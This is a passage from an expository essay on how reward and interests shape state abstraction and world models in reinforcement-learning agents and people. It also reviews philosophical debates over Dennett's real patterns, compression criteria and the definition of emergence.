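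What an animal can ignore depends on its discount factor γ as well as its reward. When γ is 0.99, a constant reward r is worth 100r, so berries change the value by 5 under the first reward, and an animal with a tolerance of 0.5 can no longer ignore them.

A grouping that suits one reward can be useless for another. Suppose the four kinds of patch are equally common and an animal has recorded only which ones have ants. If it then comes to want only berries, its records don't help it choose a patch, and it can expect a value of 5, compared with 10 for an animal that knows which patches have berries. The reward determines what the animal needs to predict, whereas the forecaster and the sailor had to choose their prediction targets.

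### What a grouping has to preserve

A state abstraction groups states that an agent then treats alike. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put the many existing proposals into one framework with five levels. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, they restate what each level preserves and what an agent can safely do with it. The table lists the levels from finest to coarsest. Q-learning, in the last column, is a method that corrects its estimates of action values after each experience.

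| States in a group agree on | Does the best plan for the groups stay best in the original problem? | Does Q-learning on the groups find a best policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards, and the chance of reaching each group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
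| The best action | Not always | Not always |

The first level is bisimulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls it model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states s and t belong together only if, for every action a and every group g,

R(s,a) = R(t,a), and the total of T(s,a,s′) over s′ in g equals the total of T(t,a,s′) over s′ in g.

This resembles how computational mechanics groups pasts by their futures, except that only differences that eventually affect reward matter. If every reward were zero, all states would fall into one group.

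The rule can still separate states with the same reward. Suppose that digging turns up ants with probability 0.8 in damp soil and 0.2 in dry soil. An anteater gets no reward for dampness itself, but bisimulation has to separate the two soils because they lead to ants at different rates. The distinctions an agent needs to make therefore depend on how its world works as well as on its reward.

Walsh and colleagues compare the coarser levels in a small grid world. Each state has a position (coordinates X and Y), a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the colour, for a penalty of one plus the colour's current number, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty of one. A grouping that preserves the values of all actions under the best policy must keep the position and the colour, because the penalty for raising the colour depends on the current colour. A grouping that preserves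 only the best action and its value needs just the position, because raising the colour is never the best action. With ten colours and ten counter values, the first grouping reduces the 100 states at each position to ten, and the second reduces them to one.

If the description preserves only the best action, it reduces to X, and planning with X goes wrong. The same move may be best in two positions even though one is much closer to a large reward. An agent that merges them can't tell which one an earlier move would lead to, so it misjudges that move.

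The coarser levels also leave an agent less prepared for surprises. If something blocks the best action, an agent that knows only that action and its value doesn't know which action is second best or how much it would lose by taking it.

### Nearly the same

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that often no two situations are identical, and that finding an exact abstraction often means solving the whole problem first, which defeats the purpose. Exact matches are especially rare under bisimulation, because a difference of 0.0001 in one reward puts two states in separate groups.

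Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no test in 2004 with a distance between states, called a bisimulation metric. In one common form it satisfies

d(s,t) = max over a of [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ W_d(s,t,a) ].

To get W_d, pair off the possible outcomes of taking a in s with those of taking it in t, in whatever proportions keep the average distance between partners smallest. That smallest average is W_d. The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides, but repeated calculation converges on a single answer. For two patches that differ only in berries, the rewards differ by 0.05 and each patch leads only to itself, so

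d = 0.05 + 0.9d,

which gives 0.5. For two patches that differ only in ants it gives 10.

Two states never differ in value by more than this distance. They may differ by much less, because the metric uses the action on which the states differ most, even if no sensible agent would take it. In the grid world, the penalty for raising the colour is 1 when the colour is 0 and 10 when it is 9. The distance between those two states is therefore at least 9, although their values are the same.

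Abel and colleagues ask a more practical question, which is how much reward an agent loses by acting on an approximate grouping. Suppose it groups states only if their best-policy action values differ by no more than ε. Planning with the groups introduces a new error of up to ε at each step, and these add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate a good one by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Since it may repeat such mistakes for ever, the total loss is at most

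2ε/(1 − γ)².

For the patches, with ε at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 100. No patch has a value above 10.5, so the bound rules nothing out. An animal that chose between two ant patches without looking for berries would in fact lose at most 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 here, or 1/200 of the range of possible values. If the agent instead groups states by similar rewards and transition probabilities, the bound also grows with the number of states.

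The theorem shows that a small enough tolerance is safe, but in simple cases it greatly overstates how much reward could be lost. Abel and colleagues also simulated a variety of environments and found that approximate grouping made the tasks smaller with a limited loss of reward.

### Models that predict only what planning needs

An agent can also plan with a model of the world that it has learned, and the reward then affects which parts of that model have to be accurate. Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a precise account of this in 2020. Planning methods repeatedly take a guess v at the worth of each state and improve it by looking one step ahead. For a single action, this step, a Bellman update, gives

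R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) v(s′).

Two models are value-equivalent for a given set of policies and set of guesses if all these updates are the same. Suppose berries come and go at random without affecting ants, and the reward and the guesses depend only on ants. A model can then have completely wrong probabilities for berries and still give the right updates.

This freedom shrinks as the set of guesses grows. If a guess assigns 1 to a single state s′ and 0 to every other state, the update is R(s,a) + γT(s,a,s′). If the guess is 0 everywhere, the update is R(s,a). The difference between the two updates determines T(s,a,s′), so two models that give the same updates for all these guesses and every action are the same model. An agent can leave berries out of its model only as long as it never has to evaluate anything that depends on them.

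DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, also published in 2020, is the best-known application of this idea. It turns a board position or a video-game screen into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Given an imagined move, it calculates the next hidden state and predicts the reward, the value of the resulting situation and the moves worth considering. It searches through many imagined sequences of moves before it acts. Training corrects those predictions but doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen. MuZero can therefore drop irrelevant detail but doesn't have to, so we can't tell from its training alone what its hidden states leave out.

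Researchers now treat this as one choice among several. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts world models by what their compressed states are sufficient for, such as prediction, control or memory. It groups MuZero with two later systems, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, as models that keep only what their planning updates need. Models that learn to reproduce every pixel are at the other extreme. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that a model of the world should preserve answers to a set of queries, and that its designers must state the queries, the time horizon and the tolerance. A claim about patterns in Dennett's frames needs much the same settings before it is true or false.

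Some current systems describe the world directly in terms of the agent's goals. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes an agent that learns skills, each meant to make some statement about the world true. The agent's abstract description of a state consists only of those statements. However, the model that predicts what a skill will do can still use the full current state, including features that are not part of any goal.

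### People in mazes

People seem to simplify in a similar way. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues had participants plan routes through mazes on a grid and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their model, a planner chooses which obstacles to think about. Each simplified maze is scored by how well the resulting plan would work in the real maze, minus a penalty for every obstacle included.

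Suppose keeping an obstacle in mind lowers the reward as much as taking one extra step. An obstacle across the direct route is worth including if forgetting it would add six steps, but one in a far corner isn't. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included and tended to remember them better.

The model better explains which simplification people end up with than how they find it. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplified versions, and comparing the plans for all of them takes far more work than planning once with every obstacle. Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about exact abstractions. People presumably use some shortcut, such as looking along the likely route first.

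A participant can disregard the obstacle in the far corner without concluding that the corner is empty. The obstacle is still on the screen, and it would matter if someone put the destination behind it.

### Agents with many goals

Someone who might be sent anywhere in the maze can't leave the corner out of their map. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind, which is the strongest limit on how far an agent's interests can shape its picture of the world. They show that anyone who can query a sufficiently competent agent about enough goals can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

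The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Nothing is assumed about how anyone built or trained it. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

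|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often digging in damp soil turns up ants. The agent can meet its goal either by turning left and then finding ants in at most k of its next 100 digs in damp soil, or by turning right and then finding them in more than k. Its first turn shows which option it is aiming for. If the true probability is 0.8, the best agent turns right for every k up to 79 and left from 80 onwards, so the outsider can estimate the probability from where the agent switches, without digging.

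For a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06 for that probability. The margin is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, if its goals have up to 1,001 sub-goals. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the perfect agent's margin at 101 sub-goals is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may treat such a rare event as impossible.

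The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind doesn't reveal any single transition probability. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to succeed immediately, and either action's probability of success, taken alone, could still have any value.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. These agents learned by wandering randomly, for various lengths of time, through a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was of no use. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This shows that the method can work when the assumptions don't strictly hold, but the environment was too small to show how well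 it would work in one of realistic size.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that randomise, with somewhat larger errors, if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin at each forced choice would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need to handle far fewer goals than the original statement suggests, since choices between two sequences are enough.

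The result for agents that can't see the full state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, the best policy for these goals is to wander at random, and the agent may achieve a goal without finding out. It must still know the true probabilities to make that first move well, because the goals refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. He also thinks the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

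The theorem's strength therefore depends on what the goals cover. If the goals concern only ants, and berries have no effect on ants or on where the agent can go, then ants and positions form a smaller process of their own. The theorem guarantees an accurate model of that process and nothing about berries. But few things are this isolated. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns an agent with a single interest that must keep doing well while its environment changes in many ways. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains informally that such an agent must learn the causes of whatever it cares about, then the causes of those causes, and so on. For example, an anteater that had to cope with any change of climate would have to learn about rain.

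So broad interests and varied circumstances both push agents towards a fuller model of the same world, but the agents don't necessarily think in the same terms. Richens and colleagues claim only that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The 2026 paper *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* observes that even action policies can count as implicit models, which makes "world model" a very broad term. The facts may be present in a form that is hard to extract, as with usable information. An agent with a detailed model may also still rely on coarse groups for most decisions, just as people who know about individual ants still speak of an infestation.

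### Real, or only represented

The example of the patches of ground suggests that interests affect how an observer represents the world but don't change what is real. Berries still exist around an animal that ignores them, and the animal can look for them if its tastes change. An observer who wants neither ants nor berries could work out both ways of grouping the patches, just as Jones could check Brown's pattern without using it.

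Agents can also be wrong about what matters to them. If damp and dry soil are equally common, an anteater that doesn't distinguish them will find ants in half its digs, when it could have found them in 80 per cent by telling them apart. Its way of dividing up the ground serves its own interests poorly. It is hard to see how that could happen if interests settled what was real.

Some categories seem to exist because of interests. Leaves, insects and carrion may have little in common except that some animal can live on them, and a chemist who had never studied digestion would have no reason to group them as food. What counts as food depends on the animal's body, as does what counts as poison. Chocolate poisons dogs in amounts that don't harm people, and that difference isn't a matter of perspective. Interests of this kind are part of the world that a description has to cover, and once the data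 include the animal's digestion, "food" helps to predict which animals will thrive.

The theorem about general agents gives limited help with ontology because it starts from a set of states that someone has already chosen. Richens and colleagues note that researchers who look for world models inside neural networks often assume the states too, or use a separate method to find them. Suppose a biologist described the ground only by the number of ants per square metre, and those densities were enough to predict later densities. The theorem would then guarantee that a competent agent had an accurate model of densities, but not that it had a model of single ants, which the biologist's states don't include.

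## Whether every pattern is real if tolerance is free

An observer who accepts enough mismatch can find any pattern in any data. Frame A can be described as a bar code with 225 wrong dots, or as a chessboard, a portrait or a page of static with some other number of wrong dots. McAllister argues that the data give no reason to prefer one of these patterns over the others, so if any pattern is real, all patterns are.

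### McAllister's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. All evidence about the world comes as data. A structure, by which McAllister means a causal component of the world, shows itself only through the patterns it causes in data.
2. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder.
3. If only some patterns are evidence of structures, a detectable difference must separate them from the others. A test for that difference may not assume that particular structures exist, and it may not depend on anyone's interests or conventions.
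4. Noise level, projectability and economy of description all fail as tests.
5. All patterns therefore have an equal claim to correspond to structures.

Step 2 is arithmetic. For data E and any pattern A,

E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x),

where R_A is whatever makes the sum come out right. If the data are 5, 9, 4 and the pattern is 1, 2, 3, the remainder is 4, 7, 1. McAllister calls the remainder noise, without implying that anyone has made an error. For black and white dots, it is the list of places where frame and pattern differ.

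Scientists find several patterns in one dataset, and McAllister's example is the height of the sea's surface. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed in the Earth's crust and mantle. It is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of factors such as tides, currents, wind and salinity. Anyone studying the difference at Panama has to treat the bulge at the equator, which is 100,000 times larger, as noise.

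McAllister concludes that no limit on noise can be a guide to what exists, because any limit, such as 10 per cent, would be a convention. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?*, McAllister (2009) makes the same point with microwave radiation from the sky. Cosmologists take a uniform glow at about 2.7 kelvin as evidence of how matter and radiation separated in the early universe, and fluctuations some 40,000 times smaller as evidence that the universe is flat. The fluctuations also count against the philosopher James Woodward's suggestion that a pattern is spurious if its noise isn't randomly distributed. Subtracting them leaves a remainder with one warm pole and one cool pole, caused by the Earth's motion, but nobody rejects the fluctuations for that reason.

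Patterns P and Q might both fit today's data with 20 per cent noise, while in tomorrow's data P still has 20 per cent and Q has more. Most people would say only P is projectable. McAllister replies that Q is in tomorrow's data too, and that we have merely corrected our estimate of its noise. Calling P real because its noise stayed at or below 20 per cent would bring back an arbitrary threshold. He also imagines a single dataset of every observation science ever makes. The order of the observations can't determine which patterns in it are real.

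He offers a thought experiment against economy. A structure in the world causes a pattern P, which gives the shortest description of some data. The data also contain a bogus pattern Q, which nothing causes. The noise around P has other causes, and someone could rearrange them, without touching the structure behind P, so that Q compresses the new data better than P does. Economy then picks out Q, although the structure still causes P.

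### What the remainder costs

Step 2 is true, but some patterns still give shorter descriptions of a frame than others. If we describe frame A using a pattern of 900 dots, each set by a coin toss, stating the pattern takes about 900 bits. The pattern disagrees with the frame at about half the dots, scattered at random, so listing the exceptions takes about another 900. The total of about 1,800 bits is twice the length of the bit map, whereas bar code and its exceptions take about 755.

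Most patterns fail in this way whatever the frame, because nearly all of them are incompressible and save almost nothing once the remainder is added. Requiring the pattern and remainder together to be shorter than the bit map therefore excludes nearly all candidates for a given dataset, without a noise threshold. A pattern with 49 per cent noise saves almost nothing on 900 dots, but on a million dots it saves about 290 bits, minus the bits needed to state the pattern.

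Projectability has its own threshold, because Dennett asked for predictions that are better than chance. If Q is wrong about half of tomorrow's dots, it is useless to a gambler, however well it fitted today's. The order of discovery doesn't matter either, since anyone can look for a pattern in one half of the data and test it on the other. But we have to choose what counts as chance. If 60 per cent of the dots are black, always betting on black wins 60 per cent of the time, so a more elaborate pattern has to beat that.

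McAllister can answer that these calculations concern one dataset at a time, while he is asking what the world contains. His thought experiment illustrates the difference. Suppose the structure draws a bar code and the bogus pattern is a set of horizontal stripes. Someone arranges for the flipped dots to fall almost exactly where the bars and stripes differ, so the frame now shows stripes with a little noise instead of bars. The process that draws the bars still ran, but someone who chose the most economical description of the frame would miss this real cause.

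Dennett could accept this result. He already denies that frame F contains a bar code, even though the same program drew all six frames, because his criterion concerns what is in the data, not how they were made.

The thought experiment is less convincing about the stripes. They counted as bogus because nothing caused them, but in the new frame the careful placing of the flips caused them. If the arrangement is permanent, stripes will appear in further frames and people can win bets on them. If it happened only once, further frames will show that the stripes are bogus. So a test of economy can miss a structure, but McAllister hasn't shown that it picks out a pattern with no cause.

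### Caused by something

McAllister also argues directly for his conclusion. The world causes the whole dataset, so each component must have some set of causes, however anyone picks it out, and every pattern is therefore a trace of something.

That inference fails for arbitrary components. Suppose the water in a harbour stands 7 metres above the low-water mark. Seven is 5 plus 2, and perhaps the Moon contributed 5 metres and the wind 2. Seven is also 100 plus −93, but nothing raised the water by 100 metres. McAllister could reply that the Moon and the wind together are responsible for the 100, since they produced the total from which someone took it. But then every arbitrary component of the height is a trace of the same causes, which undermines his further suggestion that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures. (In 2026 he calls this suggestion a hunch that goes beyond his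 main argument.)

Being caused by something also isn't enough to make a pattern evidence of it. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. By step 2, the coin-toss pattern was certain to be in the sea-height data, with some remainder, whatever the sea was doing, so finding it there is no evidence about the sea. The amount of noise around it could be informative, but McAllister holds that noise has no bearing on whether a pattern is evidence, which looks like the weakest point in his case.

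McAllister's best support comes from the history of science. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars disregarded the dark lines that ozone in the air adds to them, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to investigate how ozone levels varied during the twentieth century. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson at first treated the microwave radiation from the sky as noise, because they were studying radio waves reflected by satellites. These cases show that people discard real patterns. But ozone absorbs at the same wavelengths in one spectrum after another, so its lines would pass Dennett's tests. McAllister needs a case in which someone learned something from a pattern that fails those tests.

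He also says that the patterns in the sea-height data are the only empirical evidence of the processes behind them. But the Earth's rotation also shows in the nightly movement of the stars and in the slow turning of a long pendulum's swing. Ladyman calls such agreement triangulation, and says the idea that independent lines of evidence should support a theory goes back at least to Robert Boyle. Triangulation also saves bits, since one rate of rotation helps to describe all three sets of data. The coin-toss pattern has no counterpart in the star or pendulum data. McAllister also rejects agreement between datasets as a test, but in this example it clearly separates the bulge from the coin tosses.

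McAllister points out in the earlier paper that his view isn't relativism, since the world has all structures for every observer and only the choice of which to study varies. He adds that he wouldn't object to the conclusion that a world with every possible structure amounts to one with none. This is a serious problem for Dennett's purposes, because if every pattern is real, calling beliefs real no longer distinguishes them from the influences that astrologers see in the planets.

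### Ladyman and Ross's definition

Requiring only that a description be shorter than the bit map still admits too many patterns. An observer could write any 20 of frame A's 225 exceptions into the pattern instead of the remainder. Two separate lists take more bits than one, so the description grows from 755 to about 860 bits, but it is still shorter than the bit map. There are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose the 20, and each gives a slightly different pattern that passes Dennett's test.

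In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Don Ross tried to prevent this kind of explosion. According to McAllister, they also wanted to stop a pattern's reality from depending on an observer's tolerance for noise. Their definition has three requirements for a candidate pattern P:

- P is projectible (their spelling).
- P has a model that carries information about at least one pattern D, in an encoding with less logical depth than D's bit map.
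- No physically possible device can project D from another real pattern that has less logical depth than P.

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez (2019) explain that one thing projects another if a computation can get the second from the first, as astronomers get a planet's future position from present ones. A projectible pattern must allow such computations for several cases not yet observed. Ladyman and Ross hoped this requirement would exclude a machine whose only rule is "given this input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez object that anyone can get round it by bundling several inputs into one large input. They exclude such tricks by requiring the machine to be very simple.

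The second requirement is Dennett's economy, but measured by logical depth, a measure of running time, instead of length. It mentions a model because people sometimes have no access to the pattern itself, as with the interior of the Sun. The third requirement, the new one, is meant to remove redundant patterns. If a simpler real pattern already yields D, nobody needs P to describe D.

Ladyman and Ross's definition includes computing resources but not noise tolerance. They measure projectibility from any perspective that physics would allow someone to occupy, so the limits are physical rather than those of a particular observer. Whether a pattern counts as real can then depend on whether the device has to find a description or only run it, as in the example of the seed behind frame F. Ladyman has since explained that the definition refers to perspectives because the people who use a theory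 can't include a complete description of themselves in it.

The word "project" raises the question of tolerance again. Ladyman now says that the real patterns of science are lossy, so what the underlying system does can be recovered from them only approximately or probabilistically. The gas laws, for example, use three quantities to describe a system with around 10^23 degrees of freedom. If recovery had to be exact, simpler patterns would hardly ever make anything redundant, but if approximate recovery of D is enough to make another pattern redundant, someone has to specify how much error is allowed.

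McAllister objects that the third requirement relies on current physics to determine which devices are possible, although physics is supposed to be among the results of finding real patterns. Woodward had made a similar appeal to background knowledge, arguing that if we know an element has a fixed melting point, we know to look for a flat line in measurements of melting lead. McAllister answered that this knowledge rests on patterns in earlier data, about which the same question arises. The regress is real, but it would count against almost any scientific inference. The objection also bears mostly on attempts to build an ontology from data alone, whereas Ladyman and Ross set out to build one from science as it stands.

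McAllister also objects that the requirement allows at most one real pattern per dataset, since the simplest disqualifies the rest, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Suñé and Martínez conclude nearly the opposite, that far too many patterns pass. They disagree because they read "project" differently. For Suñé and Martínez, a pattern makes others redundant only if it yields the whole dataset exactly. The bulge at the equator doesn't yield the exact height of the sea anywhere, so it can't disqualify the difference at Panama. Their reading is closer to Ladyman and Ross's own account of projection, and on that reading McAllister's objection fails.

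### A pattern padded with noise

To show that too much passes, Suñé and Martínez restate the definition with Kolmogorov complexity, the more usual measure. They write K(D|P) for the conditional complexity of D given P, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it may use P as an input. The information that P carries about D is then K(D) − K(D|P). On their restatement, P is real if for some dataset D

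K(D) − K(D|P) > 0, and no Q has both K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P).

Their dataset starts from three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together, they make a 600-megabyte string A, and two copies of A make the 1,200-megabyte string D. Since A is random, no program much shorter than 600 megabytes can output D. Given A as input, a program of about 54 bytes can output D, because it only has to print A twice.

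Then they make a bad pattern, Q, by adding 200 megabytes of random digits to A1. The extra digits have nothing to do with D, but Q still passes. It carries information about D because it contains A1, and nothing shorter than Q can output the whole of D.

| String | Its length | Program still needed to output D | Real by the 2007 definition | Real by the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
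| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | 200 MB | about 400 MB | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 400 MB | about 400 MB | Yes | No |

The replacement compares what the patterns contribute. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), and K(P) < K(Q).

Q is dispensable for a dataset D if a simpler pattern P already provides everything Q reveals about D. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it isn't dispensable. Here Q is dispensable because A1 is half as long and Q adds nothing to what A1 reveals about D. A1 is real because no shorter pattern contains everything it reveals about D.

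This removes padding but not all redundancy. The same reasoning keeps any long stretch of A on the list, wherever it begins and ends, and there are around 10^19 stretches. Suñé and Martínez accept that long stretches count, since a researcher who had noticed only that A1 repeats would have learned something valuable. But once A is on the list, nobody needs A1 to reconstruct D, and the aim was to list only the patterns necessary for a full reconstruction.

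The near copies of bar code in frame A also do well. Each specifies 20 flipped dots. A dot in this frame has a one-in-four chance of being flipped, so specifying one flipped dot supplies 2 bits, and specifying 20 supplies 40 bits that plain bar code lacks. Plain bar code therefore doesn't make any of the near copies dispensable.

Suñé and Martínez might not mind, because they think real patterns can include accidents. Geneticists study stretches of DNA in the worm *C. elegans* where clusters of the letters A and T recur about every ten letters. The spacing may be ten rather than twenty partly by chance, yet the clusters seem to help keep some inserted genes active. Suñé and Martínez reject the minimal sufficient statistic as an account of patterns because it leaves out such accidents. It also captures all the regularity at once, whereas scientists usually find one partial regularity at a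 time.

Each part of the replacement requires a choice. The equality can hold only to within a few bits, and the number of bits depends on the programming language. Suñé and Martínez recommend a small, standard reference machine, which limits this choice but doesn't eliminate it.

The choice of dataset matters more. Suñé and Martínez admit that any random string becomes a real pattern if someone prints it twice and calls the result a dataset. They therefore require datasets that come from actual research, but leave open what qualifies. What people research depends largely on what they want to know, so interests still affect which patterns count as real, contrary to McAllister's rule that they may play no part. Suñé and Martínez claim only to offer a test for which patterns are present in a dataset, and leave open whether a pattern's reality should depend on its indispensability at all.

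### Short translations

Compression tests begin with data that somebody has already interpreted. The Santa Fe Institute's *Distinguishing genuine patterns from simple human misperceptions* (2021) gives the example of brain scans, which researchers process heavily to produce a map of activity. One team scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. Such matches are likely when researchers search many places. If a scan has 100,000 small regions, naming one takes about 17 bits, so a match in one region must save more than that to shorten the overall description.

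Millhouse's criterion in *Really Real Patterns* takes into account how complex an interpretation is. Under this criterion, a pattern is more real the shorter the program that faithfully translates the system's states into it.

The chess-playing machine in Life does well on this test. A program could read the board from a few regions of the grid, and the same program would work for every game. Someone could also interpret the changing temperature of a rock as a game of chess, but the program would need a table that pairs each reading with a position, so the table would contain the game. At about five bits a move, the table would add 400 bits to the program for a game of 80 moves and 800 bits for a game of 160.

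McAllister's arbitrary patterns do as badly as the rock. A short program can turn frame A into clean bars by averaging each block of dots, while a program that turns it into a particular coin-toss pattern has to contain about 900 bits. But an even shorter program could ignore the frame and print clean bars every time. The translation therefore has to be faithful to the system as well as short, which is why Millhouse draws on formal measures of both similarity and simplicity.

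A measure of similarity is also a measure of distortion, so someone has to decide which mistakes matter. Suppose the translated chess positions are sometimes slightly wrong. If the measure counts wrong squares, a pawn on the neighbouring square is two errors and a missing king is only one, though any chess player would consider the missing king worse. The length of the program again depends on the language. The criterion also gives a degree of reality, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off, which McAllister would call another convention.

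These choices leave much less room than a free tolerance does. No reasonable measure of similarity will make the rock count as a chess player, and no small reference machine will give a long coin-toss pattern a short description. The choices matter in close cases, such as two similar interpretations of Ella. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) explicitly includes usefulness in the criterion by making a pattern's existence depend on how well theories that include it explain and predict, and therefore on the system's dynamics.

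## Whether dynamics picks out the real levels of description

Compression tests leave people to choose the data, the language and the errors that matter, so some philosophers and physicists look instead at how a system changes over time. Some groupings of a system's states have their own laws and others don't, regardless of who observes the system.

Suppose a two-digit number goes up by 7 at every tick and drops any hundreds, so that 05 follows 98. Someone who sees only the last digit can predict every later last digit, because each digit always leads to the same next one. For example, 8 leads to 5 whether the number is 38 or 98. Someone who sees only the first digit can't do the same, because a 3 can stay a 3, as when 31 leads to 38, or become a 4, as when 38 leads to 45. Both observers sort the hundred states into ten groups of ten, but only the last digit determines its own next value.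 The best rule for the first digit, "add one", is right 70 per cent of the time.

However, someone who wants to know the number's approximate size still needs its first digit. The dynamics determines which descriptions are self-contained, but an observer may want another kind.

### A box of fluid

The philosopher of physics David Wallace considers a sealed box a few centimetres across, filled with water, chlorine or molten iron. It contains about 10^24 atoms. Each has three coordinates for position and three for velocity, so a full description takes about 6 × 10^24 numbers, which change according to Newton's laws and the forces between neighbouring atoms. Engineers describe the same box with a few smooth functions that give the density, pressure and temperature at each point. To predict how these change, they use the Navier–Stokes equations, which include constants such as viscosity but not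 the position of any atom.

Physicists can derive these equations from the behaviour of the atoms. So does the box contain a fluid as well as atoms? Wallace rejects three common answers. Some philosophers treat the two theories as separate, with neither more basic, but this makes the derivation hard to explain. Others say the fluid is all the atoms taken together. But the atoms are isolated points in empty space, whereas the theory describes a continuous fluid, and the clearest derivations he knows don't work by adding up atoms. A third group says "fluid" is only a convenient way of talking. But atoms are also higher-level than quantum fields, and today's field theories are approximations to something deeper, so by that reasoning nearly everything in science would be a convenient fiction.

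His own answer uses what he calls Dennett's criterion. A large-scale object is a pattern, and whether it is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially for explanation and prediction. Fluids count as real because nobody could calculate the flow of water through a pipe atom by atom.

Whether a theory is useful depends on who is using it. A plumber needs a theory of fluids, but a chemist studying the collision of two molecules doesn't. If usefulness determined what exists, fluids would exist for the plumber and not for the chemist. Wallace himself worries that, on a pragmatic reading, the criterion leads back to the view that fluids are convenient fictions.

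He responds by separating the mathematics from the words. Some quantities that describe the atoms, suitably combined, approximately follow equations of their own. This is a mathematical fact about the atoms, and he says there is "nothing pragmatic" about it. People have some choice in how to word the equations. They can treat the density at each point as basic and add it up to get mass, or treat the mass of each region as basic and define density from that. The equations are the same either way, so physicists use whichever wording is clearer. On this view, statements about which objects exist are translations of the mathematics, and people judge them partly by how helpful they are. The plumber and the chemist can therefore agree about everything in the box.

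This answer helps less with beliefs, the original subject of Dennett's paper. Wallace thinks people have beliefs, at certain scales and in certain circumstances, because the intentional stance predicts behaviour fairly reliably. But he offers this tentatively, since most sciences outside physics rely too heavily on ordinary language for it to be treated as a translation of equations. Nobody has yet derived the laws of belief from the behaviour of neurons, so beliefs lack the kind of mathematical support that fluids have.

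### Maps between theories

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, state the requirement of self-contained dynamics more generally. Philosophers often call a higher-level property emergent if it is surprising given the parts, but people differ in what surprises them. Carroll and Parola want a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. They treat a theory as a set of states and a rule for how the states change. Let a be a state of the detailed theory, E_α its rule, E_β the rule of the large-scale theory, and Φ a map that assigns detailed states to large-scale ones. The large-scale theory emerges if

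Φ(E_α(a)) = E_β(Φ(a)).

For the box, this means two calculations give the same result. The first follows the atoms' motion for a second and then works out the density, pressure and temperature. The second works these out first and then applies the fluid equations for a second. In the number example, 38 becomes 45, which ends in 5, and the last digit 8 on its own also leads to 5. The map has to stay the same over time, since otherwise someone could always adjust it to make the results match.

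Carroll and Parola then distinguish four types of emergence:

- Type 0 requires only the equation. An example is the classical motion of a heavy particle whose quantum wave function stays concentrated in a small region.
- Type 1 adds that both theories have parts, and that each large part consists of particular small parts near one another, as a small volume of fluid does.
- Type 2 allows large-scale things that depend on widely scattered parts, such as a treaty between countries.
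- Type 3 allows large-scale quantities that the detailed state doesn't determine at all. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect any, but some theories of consciousness need them.

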